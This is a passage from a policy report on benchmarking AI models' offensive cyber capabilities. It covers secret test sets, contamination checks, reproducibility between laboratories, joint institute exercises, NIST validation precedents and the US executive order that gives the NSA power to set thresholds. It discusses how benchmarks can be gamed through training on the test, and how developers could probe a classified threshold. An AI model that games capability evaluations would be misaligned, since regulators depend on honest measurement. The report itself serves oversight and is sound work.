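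This arrangement guards fairly well against training on the test, and it can also reveal some cases of it. If the operator randomly divides one pool of tasks into a practice set and a secret test set, a model that hasn't seen the practice tasks should do about equally well on both. If a model solves 70 of 100 practice tasks but only 50 of 100 secret ones, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 33 percentage points, so the model has probably benefited from seeing the practice tasks. With only 20 tasks in each set, the same percentages would give an interval from about −10 to 50 points, which would be inconclusive.

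Keeping the test tasks secret gives outsiders less of a say. Small laboratories can use the practice tasks, but they need the operator or an approved laboratory to produce an official score. Reviewers can check the secret tasks for errors, but fewer people will be able to do so than with an open test. The operator can partly make up for this by publishing tasks after they leave the test set, so that anyone can check whether past scores were sound. It should withhold any solutions that could still help an attacker.

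The hardest problem is that an interoperable benchmark needs several laboratories to hold the secret tasks. If each of ten laboratories has a 2% chance of leaking them each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). An operator can lower that risk by running the test itself, as NIST does for face recognition, but then nobody else can confirm the result. It is better to share the current tasks with a small number of laboratories and replace them often enough to limit the damage from a leak.

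A public specification also tells developers what kind of tasks to expect, so they can train models on thousands of similar ones. If this training makes a model better at hacking in general, its higher score is accurate. The operator can check by making small changes that shouldn't affect the difficulty, such as renaming files or rearranging a network. A large drop in the score would suggest that the model had learned the format of the tasks more than it had learned to hack.

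### A sample rule for renewal and retirement

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, recommend that designers plan for a benchmark's retirement when they create it. Otherwise it may stay in use too long, because AI companies have little reason to give up a test that makes their models look good. They propose that the operator or a government body regularly assess the benchmark, report any decision to retire all or part of it, and notify the people who use it. They deliberately don't set exact thresholds for retirement.

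The following rule fills in some numbers for a benchmark with 60 secret tasks:

1. **Regular renewal.** Every six months, the operator replaces the 20 oldest tasks with tasks from the reserve. No task stays in use for more than 18 months, and the 40 that remain serve as anchor tasks, which link the old scores to the new ones.
2. **Urgent withdrawal.** If a solution leaks or a reviewer finds a serious error, the operator withdraws the task within a week and recalculates the affected scores. For a test of discovering unknown flaws, it also withdraws a task when the flaw becomes public.
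3. **Contamination check.** At each renewal, leading models attempt both the outgoing and the incoming tasks. So does an older open-weight model, trained before either group existed, to show whether one group is simply harder. If the leading models do unusually well on the outgoing tasks, the operator replaces the other 40 as well.
4. **Saturation.** When two models each solve at least 90% of the tasks, the operator adds a harder set within three months. The old tasks remain as a basic check.
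5. **Retirement.** The operator retires the whole benchmark if more than a quarter of its tasks have leaked or have errors, or if the skill it measures no longer matters. It publishes the reasons, explains how to interpret old scores, recommends a replacement and gives developers a way to appeal.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests using tasks for the harder set on which the best models score between 0.1% and 10%. The lower limit matters because if every model scores zero, nobody can tell whether the tasks are hard or broken.

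The saturation rule would have worked for Cybench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on Anthropic's version, so the operator would have started adding harder tasks before Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. The rule would have worked less well for Zero Energy, which went from unsolved to fully solved in one model generation. Three months is also a short time to build a replacement, since Zero Energy took five months to build. The operator should have the next set of tasks ready before models reach 90%.

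Even without a harder set, the rule requires 40 new tasks a year, and each one needs testing and review. If a grant paid only for the first version, the benchmark would start to go out of date as soon as it was finished.

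## Checking that different laboratories get the same answer

Even with a full specification and fresh secret tasks, two laboratories may get different scores for the same model. To measure the difference, several laboratories have to run the benchmark on that model and compare results. Laboratories that test chemicals and materials have done this for decades, and the international standard ISO 5725 describes how.

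### Repeatability and reproducibility

ISO 5725 defines repeatability as how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test on the same item, with the same method, staff and equipment, within a short time. It defines reproducibility as how closely results agree when different laboratories use the same method on identical items. In an AI benchmark, the item is one exact version of a model, and the equipment includes the computers and hosting software.

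The standard measures both with standard deviations. Suppose one laboratory runs a benchmark many times on the same model, and its scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Chance alone could cause that, since a model with a 20% chance of success on each of 400 attempts would have exactly that spread. Suppose also that each laboratory has its own long-run average, because of differences in hosting and software, and that these averages have a standard deviation of 4 points. The total spread between single results from different laboratories is then:

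s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²) = √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5

Here s_r is the spread within a laboratory, s_L is the spread between laboratories, and s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation. To find how far apart two results could be by chance, ISO 5725 multiplies s_R by 2.8 (roughly 1.96 × √2), which gives about 12.5 points. So if one laboratory reports 50% for model X and another reports 60% for model Y, the two models could be equally good.

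If one laboratory had tested both models, a gap of more than 5.6 points (2.8 × 2) would be enough, because the laboratory's peculiarities would affect both scores. This works only if they affect both models equally, which they would not if the scaffold suited one model better than the other.

Averaging more runs does little to bring different laboratories' results closer together. If each laboratory averaged ten runs, the 12.5-point limit would fall only to 11.3. Halving the spread between laboratories, for example by fixing more of the settings, would reduce the limit to 7.9 with one run each.

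### The first joint exercise

Government evaluators got their first figures on this in late 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot in which the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They used public question sets, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension). The last row of the table is the standard deviation of the three results:

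| | GSM8K, first results | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| Spread | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

On GSM8K, the institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap in their scores to differences in how their software extracted answers and in how much text the model could write while reasoning. After they fixed these differences, the gap shrank by about three-quarters.

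The SQuAD2.0 results differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. The 4.7-point difference shows how much results from competent laboratories can vary when a specification doesn't set the prompt, even on a simple question set. It doesn't measure reproducibility in the ISO sense, which requires every laboratory to use the same method.

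Three laboratories are also too few to estimate well how much results vary between them. With three results, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate, compared with about two-thirds to twice the estimate with eight.

The agreement after debugging is weaker evidence than it looks, because laboratories that can see each other's scores tend to look for mistakes in whichever score differs and stop looking once the scores match. In a formal comparison, laboratories should submit their results before seeing anyone else's. The institutes discussed registering their methods in advance.

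### The joint exercise on agents

A second exercise, in February 2025, covered testing in different languages. The third was the first to include cyber tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The US isn't on the list, though it remains a member of the network and the exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench.

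Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the one on cyber. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier capture-the-flag tasks. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

The institutes began with a common baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and access to a command line and Python. Then they changed one setting at a time:

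- **Randomness.** Model E's success rate fell when the institutes turned up the randomness of its output, while Model F's hardly changed. The report's summary of findings has the two models the other way round, and so does the shorter account in AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.
- **Prompts.** Different instructions had no statistically significant effect. But Model E's average on InterCode fell from 67.5% with the standard prompt to 62.0% with one that asked for explicit reasoning.
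- **Tools.** Removing the Python tool or the command-line tools made little difference to success, because the models found ways round the loss, such as starting Python from the command line. They used far more tokens, though. On InterCode, Model F's token use increased 120-fold without the Python tool.
- **Token budget.** Doubling the limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it had mostly been repeating itself.

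The lack of a significant effect from prompts is not enough reason to let laboratories choose their own, because the confidence intervals were wide and a real drop of 5.5 points would be larger than the whole reproducibility spread in the earlier example. The finding about tokens is out of date for the best models. Models E and F solved only about one in ten Cybench tasks, whereas in UK AISI's later tests, leading models kept making progress up to 100 million tokens.

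The most useful finding for a shared benchmark is that faults in the test environment can cause models to fail tasks. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode attempts and 13% of Model E's. A match doesn't prove that the fault caused the failure, because the model might still have found another route. On one task, the agents couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. Another task's instructions gave a file the wrong name, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A laboratory with a working connection or a corrected prompt would get a higher score for the same model.

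Chance also had a large effect on results for individual tasks. On 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so two laboratories that each made one attempt per task would often disagree about which tasks it could do. Ten attempts per task reduced the uncertainty in the overall success rate only slightly more than five did.

AI judges would add another source of disagreement. In the fraud and leaks strand, two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases about whether an agent had behaved safely. A cyber benchmark that checks for a flag avoids most of this problem unless it also uses AI to look for cheating.

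The exercise didn't measure reproducibility. Each institute changed different settings, and the statistical model Seah and colleagues used had terms for the benchmark, task, AI model, tokens, tools, prompt and randomness, but not for the laboratory. The exercise therefore shows which settings can cause results to disagree, but not how much they would still disagree if every laboratory used the same settings. To measure that, all three institutes would have to repeat the full baseline on the same AI models and publish their results separately.

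### Two institutes and two Chinese models

In 2026, CAISI and UK AISI each assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, so both institutes could test the same models without relying on the developers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the UK results.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | CTF-Archive (285 puzzles) for both models, but only a subset for DeepSeek; ExploitBench (41 flaws in V8) for GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks and several cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, for both models |
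| Limit per attempt | 1 million weighted tokens on CTF-Archive; 300 messages on ExploitBench | 2.5 million tokens on narrow tasks; 100 million on The Last Ones |
| Hosting | Its own cloud servers | Not the developers' own services |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% on CTF-Archive (estimated), against 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar to Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks; below Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones |
| GLM-5.2 | 39% on CTF-Archive and 21% on ExploitBench; cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6 | Similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and to Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones |
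| Distance behind the leading models | DeepSeek: about 8 months across five subjects; GLM-5.2: about 4 months on cyber | 4 to 7 months on cyber |

The conclusions about GLM-5.2 are the easiest to compare because both institutes used Claude Opus 4.6 as a reference. Although their tasks, limits and hosting differed, both found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. This is good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on one laboratory's methods, but the finding is rough, since "similar" could cover a fairly large difference. On CTF-Archive alone, GLM-5.2 scored about 7 points lower than Opus 4.6.

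The tests have no tasks in common, so the percentages can't be compared between institutes, and nobody can calculate a reproducibility standard deviation from these reports. CAISI gives GLM-5.2's CTF-Archive score as 39.3%, plus or minus 2.9 points. That margin covers only the chance variation expected with 285 tasks, not any difference that another laboratory's set-up might make.

Even the token limits are hard to compare. CAISI counts each output token in full, each unique input token as 0.23, and each token of total input as a further 0.02. The agent described earlier, which rereads its history on each of 100 calls, handles 5.1 million tokens. If 50,000 of its input tokens are unique, CAISI would count only about 0.2 million. If UK AISI counts every token, the same run would use twice UK AISI's limit for narrow tasks but only a fifth of CAISI's budget, even though CAISI's budget looks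 smaller.

CAISI's figure of 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and UK AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months don't necessarily conflict, because CAISI's also covers mathematics, science, software engineering and abstract reasoning. Only one of its nine benchmarks tested cyber. The two institutes' published cyber results are consistent in that both put DeepSeek below Opus 4.6. UK AISI considered Opus 4.5 DeepSeek's closest match, but CAISI didn't publish a CTF-Archive score for that model, so its results can't confirm the match.

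UK AISI's range of lag estimates also combines different results. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind and DeepSeek was 5. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, GLM-5.2 was almost 7 months behind. DeepSeek did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which came out 7 months earlier and wasn't a leading cyber model even then, so DeepSeek's lag on that test was probably longer than the headline figure. The institute considers its cyber ranges weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also points out that a model may get stuck on a range because it can't manage a long plan, rather than because it lacks the cyber skill for the next step.

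A lag in months is a coarse measure because it depends on when companies release models. GLM-5.2's lag is 4 months if it matches Opus 4.6 and 7 months if it matches Opus 4.5, though these are consecutive versions of one company's model. A short lag can also correspond to a large gap in ability. Mythos Preview appeared about two months before GLM-5.2 and scored 57% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

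The estimate is still useful to defenders as a rough guide to how long they have before criminals can download a model as capable as today's best. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag seems to be shrinking. But the institute warns that the new figure doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' capabilities, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes later results for another Chinese model as fitting the same pattern.

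The institutes could turn this loose agreement into a proper measurement with little extra work, because both use the Inspect software and they have already published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. Each could host the same copy of GLM-5.2 and run the same 40 tasks ten times. They should also agree on the numerical precision at which they store the weights. CAISI used a compressed version because that seemed to be what the developer served to users. To check for configuration errors, it reproduced two of the developer's published scores. It also found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt the developer had supplied, so a laboratory that didn't know about the prompt would have underestimated the model.

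### How NIST qualifies testing laboratories

A comparison between two or three government institutes can't show whether a private company or a university would get the same result. In other fields, accreditation helps with this. An independent body inspects a laboratory and confirms that it is competent to perform particular tests.

The main international standard for this is ISO/IEC 17025. It requires a laboratory to be impartial, train its staff, maintain its equipment, check that its methods work, keep records and estimate the uncertainty in its results. The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. Accreditation covers a specific list of tests, so a laboratory accredited to test encryption software isn't automatically accredited to test AI models.

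NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) accredits laboratories using the general standard and a handbook for each field. A programme for AI cyber benchmarks would need its own handbook, explaining, for example, how to isolate an agent from the internet and how to review transcripts for cheating. It could also support US proposals to give independent assessors a role in AI policy.

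A common way to check laboratories in practice is proficiency testing. An organiser sends every laboratory the same item and compares each result with a reference value:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and σ is the normal spread between laboratories. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores below −3 or above 3 must find out what went wrong. If an open-weight model has a reference score of 50%, σ is 4.5 points, and a laboratory reports 38%, then z is −2.7, which is a warning to check the laboratory's set-up.

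Open-weight models are good test items because every laboratory can have an identical copy, and they are cheap to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI spent an average of $0.28 per task with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5.

### Cryptographic validation and its queue

NIST's closest precedent in cybersecurity is the Cryptographic Module Validation Program. A cryptographic module is hardware or software that encrypts data or protects encryption keys, such as the encryption library in a phone. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information, so companies have a strong reason to take part.

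NIST doesn't do the testing itself. As Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, explain, NVLAP-accredited laboratories test modules against a US standard called FIPS 140-3. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then check the laboratories' work. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the stages:

1. A company hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and reviews its documentation.
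2. The laboratory sends its evidence to the programme with a signed letter recommending validation, and the programme collects a fee for some types of submission.
3. Government staff make a quick first check and return any obvious problems to the laboratory.
4. The module waits until reviewers are free.
5. The reviewers send comments, and the laboratory answers them, with more testing if necessary. This can take several rounds.
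6. After a final check, the programme issues a certificate and adds the module to a public list.

Federal agencies in both countries accept the programme's validations, which is something AI testing hasn't achieved. But the programme has been very slow. In June 2022, NIST acknowledged a "significant backlog". The programme began accepting modules for review under FIPS 140-3 that year, and by early 2024 only 19 had completed the process, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST responded with a two-year interim validation for modules that had joined the queue before 2024.

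NIST says that the interim option "greatly ramped up processing", but Lawlor (2025), in slides for the testing company Lightship Security, concluded that it hadn't significantly shortened the wait. In late September 2025, 236 modules were in process and about 15 people were working across the programme. Only seven modules had been validated in August and September. At that pace, clearing the list would have taken more than five years, which is how long a FIPS 140-3 certificate lasts.

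The timeline of one Intel module supports Lawlor's view, at least for 2025. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs shows that the module joined the queue by June 2025 and waited 250 days for review to begin. The review and comments took another 91 days, for a total of 341 days, not counting the laboratory's own testing.

The queue has since become shorter. The programme aimed to eliminate it by mid-2026. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 182 modules, 23% fewer than 14 months earlier. Of the 174 that it identified, only 12 were waiting for a reviewer, eight of them for less than a month. Most of the others were under review or in a round of comments. So most modules no longer wait long for a review to start, but the review itself can still take months. SafeLogic submitted one module in May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted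 to CMVP*), and it was still in the comment stage six months later.

Celi and colleagues admit that testing and validation often take too long for the industry, partly because much of the work is manual. NIST has been building a system in which laboratories submit their evidence in a standard machine-readable format. Software identifies which requirements apply to a module and shows the laboratory what is missing. The team had a working prototype by September 2024, but people still had to assess some kinds of evidence.

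### What would transfer to AI

| Feature of cryptographic validation | Use in an AI cyber benchmark |
|---|---|
| Accredited laboratories do the testing | Transfers, with a new handbook and regular proficiency tests |
| Government staff check the evidence | Transfers, but they need to rerun some tests as well as read reports |
| Two countries accept one validation | Transfers, if both trust the laboratories and the tasks |
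| Machine-readable evidence | Transfers well, because test software already records most of it |
| Published test requirements | Transfers for the rules and scoring, but not for the secret tasks |
| A pass or a fail | Transfers poorly, because officials need to know how capable a model is and how uncertain the score is |
| A certificate that lasts five years | Doesn't transfer |
| A full government review before any result counts | Doesn't transfer at current speeds |

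Time is the biggest obstacle, because a process that takes 341 days would be too slow for AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra could take control of a far better protected network than any that Opus 4.6 had beaten. An AI result should apply only to one exact version of a model, and evaluators should repeat the test when the developer changes the model or when better scaffolds become available.

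Two laboratories that check whether a cryptographic module uses an approved encryption method should get the same answer. Their scores for a model on a cyber benchmark could differ, because the scores depend partly on elicitation, which is the work a laboratory does to draw out the model's abilities. A developer that wants its model to look safe could hire a laboratory that makes little effort, and the paperwork might still be in order. Cryptographic validation has a similar conflict of interest, since the company pays the laboratory that tests its product, but a clear list of requirements leaves less room for lenient testing.

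NIST could reduce both problems by approving laboratories in advance, letting them publish results immediately, and then rerunning a random sample. If it retested 10% of results, a laboratory that consistently underestimated models would have an 88% chance of being retested at least once in its first 20 reports (1 − 0.9^20). The retest would expose the underestimate only if the two results differed by more than the reproducibility limit. To estimate that limit, NIST would first have to run a comparison between laboratories, which nobody has yet published for a cyber benchmark.

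## Deciding who sets the benchmark and the threshold in the United States

Someone has to decide how high a model's score must be before the government acts on it, even if every laboratory can reproduce that score. In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, makes that decision. NIST has only a consulting role.

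### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order divides the work like this:

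| Role | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Building and maintaining the benchmarking process | The Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War, through the NSA director; the Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks |
| Advising on the process | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology adviser; the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST |
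| Deciding | The NSA director |
| Advising on the decision | The National Cyber Director, the science and technology adviser, the CISA director and others from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) |

The order lists NIST as an adviser on the process but not on the decision. The NSA director could still ask for NIST's opinion on the decision, but the order doesn't require it.

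The order is ambiguous about what the director decides. It requires the departments to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the director, which could mean choosing the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has crossed it, or both. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes the phrase to mean the decision about particular models. If it means both, the same official could change the threshold after seeing a model's score.

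The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", and it can help the government choose those partners. This period ends when the partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days.

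An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day period. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, former White House adviser David Sacks called the cut to 30 calendar days a "game changer" because developers could fit the shorter period around their other preparations for a release. Sacks also said the framework should apply only to models that represent a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability. The order contains no such limit, and adding one could let gradual improvements escape review. Suppose a step-change means a rise of 10 points on the classified benchmark over the developer's previous model. A developer whose successive models scored 50, 58, 66 and 74 would never trigger a review, although the last model scored 24 points higher than the first.

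Section 3 of the order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence, permit or approval before a release. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a new law or an existing legal power to create such a requirement lawfully, and the order doesn't invoke an existing power.

The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order also leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work of building the benchmark.

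### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would meet officials the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework isn't, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Classification therefore doesn't explain why smaller developers can't read the framework.

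*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models made by US companies are exempt from the review. This may make little difference for now, since leading open-weight models have been several months behind the best closed ones. But an open-weight model that crossed the threshold would be the most important kind to review before release, because its developer can't withdraw it after people have downloaded it.

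The framework was still secret in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No public version appears to have come out by early December.

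In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official as saying that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy seems to give US authorities the first turn at testing rather than ban foreign testing. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and it had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But the pre-release period is short, so the longer US testers take, the less time anyone else has to check their result.

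### How voluntary the process is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says the shutdown lasted 19 days. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

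Think tanks on the left and the right have called this licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the same two cases.

Both cases happened before the government finished the framework, so they aren't evidence of how it works. But they show that the government has other ways to stop a release, and that developers know this. A company deciding whether to volunteer has to consider what might happen if it refuses. NIST is also part of the Commerce Department, so developers may find it harder to see its AI centre as a neutral laboratory.

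The arrangement may change again soon. On 29 September, six technology companies signed voluntary commitments on controls and audits for their most advanced models, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). They agreed to work with independent auditors, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. Days later, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* says the task force has 120 days to produce a report on what role the government should have. The report is therefore due in early 2027 and could recommend a different division of work between the NSA and NIST.

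### CAISSI's agreements with developers

CAISI, NIST's AI centre, tests many of the same companies' models under separate agreements. Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements didn't cover every leading developer or require the government to publish anything about the tests. In May 2026, the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that NIST had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan.

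| | Executive order | CAISSI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Advanced cyber capabilities | National security capabilities, including cyber |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after public release |
| Tests | Classified | Both unclassified and classified |
| Result | A decision about whether the model is covered | Findings, with no official threshold |
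| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

CAISI had a working evaluation programme before the order was issued, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. It can also retest a model after release, when better scaffolds may have made the model more capable. The order's access period doesn't provide for retesting.

The two programmes overlap. CAISI chairs a task force that includes the NSA, and task force members can take part in classified tests under the agreements. NSA staff might therefore test the same model twice, once with CAISI and once for the order. Running one set of tests and sharing the results would be more efficient, but nobody outside the government knows whether the agencies do this.

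CAISI is in a weaker position to publish. Hickok and De Mooy both say that within days of the order, the administration told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the models it had assessed. Its public assessments of Chinese open-weight models can't help outsiders check what the government has concluded about the strongest American models. The centre still publishes advice on methods, including the draft on uplift that NIST released in November.

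### The case for the NSA

The NSA knows things about attackers that a measurement agency doesn't. Benchmark designers have to decide which model abilities would give attackers something new, which depends on what attackers can already do. If a hostile group already has good tools for attacking a certain kind of router, a model that can attack those routers may add little. Intelligence about real targets could also help designers choose realistic defences for a simulated network.

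OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, made a broader version of this argument when he welcomed the order. He said the government has "unique visibility" into threats and access to classified systems that companies don't have, according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*. That is a good reason to involve the NSA in choosing tasks, but not necessarily to let its director make the final decision. Lehane was talking about the government as a whole, including agencies such as CISA.

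The other argument for the arrangement is secrecy. Hickok, who opposes it, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also makes the benchmark harder to game, because a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't train a model to score just below it.

This protection could weaken with use, since developers can ask whether a model under development would be covered. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and a developer tests versions whose scores it can predict. If each yes-or-no answer halves the range where the threshold could be, five answers will narrow it to about 3 points (100/2⁵). A real developer couldn't predict its classified scores that well, but it could still learn something about the threshold. The NSA could limit how often each developer may ask, as NIST does for developers of face recognition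 software.

Some parts of the process also need more secrecy than others. Test items have to stay secret, but evaluators can withhold them without classifying them. Classification makes sense for items that reveal intelligence or unpatched flaws. There seems to be much less reason to keep the number of tasks, the token budget or the method for calculating uncertainty secret.

### The case against one agency doing both jobs

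The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check on either. This goes slightly too far, because the order requires the director to consult other officials and lets the government share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But those officials don't necessarily repeat the test, and the government can decide that sharing isn't appropriate.

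Outside checks are important because even competent evaluators make mistakes. The test environments for the joint exercise on agents and the UK institute's Zero Energy range both had faults, which outsiders know about because the evaluators published them. A similar error in the NSA's benchmark might leave a dangerous model without the covered designation or give it to a less capable one, and people outside the process would have no way to find out.

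A decision could also be wrong by chance. Suppose the threshold is 50% on 40 equally hard tasks, and a model has a 45% chance of solving each one. With one attempt per task, it would reach the threshold in nearly a third of tests. With ten attempts per task, it would do so in less than 3% of tests. A developer told only that its model is "covered" can't know how many attempts per task the test used.

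The NSA also has an interest in the result, because designating a model leads the government to ask for early access to it. Most testing systems try to avoid this kind of conflict of interest, though having one doesn't mean the NSA's director would misuse the power.

Secrecy also makes oversight harder. Hickok notes that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Lawyers writing in WSGR Data Advisor expect the process to work as a classified intelligence function, without the public consultation that normally comes with a new federal rule. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official quoted by Federal News Network, worries that classified benchmarks and non-disclosure rules will delay access to new models for the people who defend computer systems.

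### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, which are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government. The four candidates it names are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The assessors would evaluate the models, but federal agencies would still make the decision. The government already approves cloud services in roughly this way through its FedRAMP programme.

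These centres have secure buildings and experience in cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on funding from the developers whose models they would test. This avoids one of the main problems with private evaluators, which need a developer's permission and sometimes its money.

Even if the centres are independent of developers, they may not be independent of the NSA. They already work for the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, and an assessor may not want to tell its main customer that the customer's benchmark is faulty. The government could reduce this problem by sending the assessor's findings to the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the department's inspector general at the same time. It could also have two centres test the same model separately, and compare their scores before either sees the other's.

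The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the proposal would also take time. Whether it fits into 30 days depends mostly on the paperwork. The UK institute ran its Zero Energy tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but government review in NIST's programme for encryption products can take months. An assessor could therefore do the testing in time, but only if officials don't start their own full review afterwards.

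The proposal also covers the trusted partners. About 100 organisations have early access to advanced models, according to De Mooy, but the government hasn't published its criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write public criteria, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, based on what an organisation does. NIST would be well suited to this because it could consult hospitals, banks and utilities openly without revealing anything about the benchmark. Public criteria wouldn't guarantee fair choices, but they would let a rejected applicant see which requirement it hadn't met.

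### A public trigger with secret tests

De Mooy accepts that some testing should stay classified, but wants the government to publish what makes a model subject to review. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government publishes limits, such as encryption key length or chip performance, so that companies know their obligations, but keeps its own assessment methods secret.

The comparison is imperfect because a company knows the length of its encryption key before it sells the product, but can't know how well an AI model will hack until someone tests it. The result also depends on the test conditions, so the same model could score above a published threshold with one token budget and below it with another.

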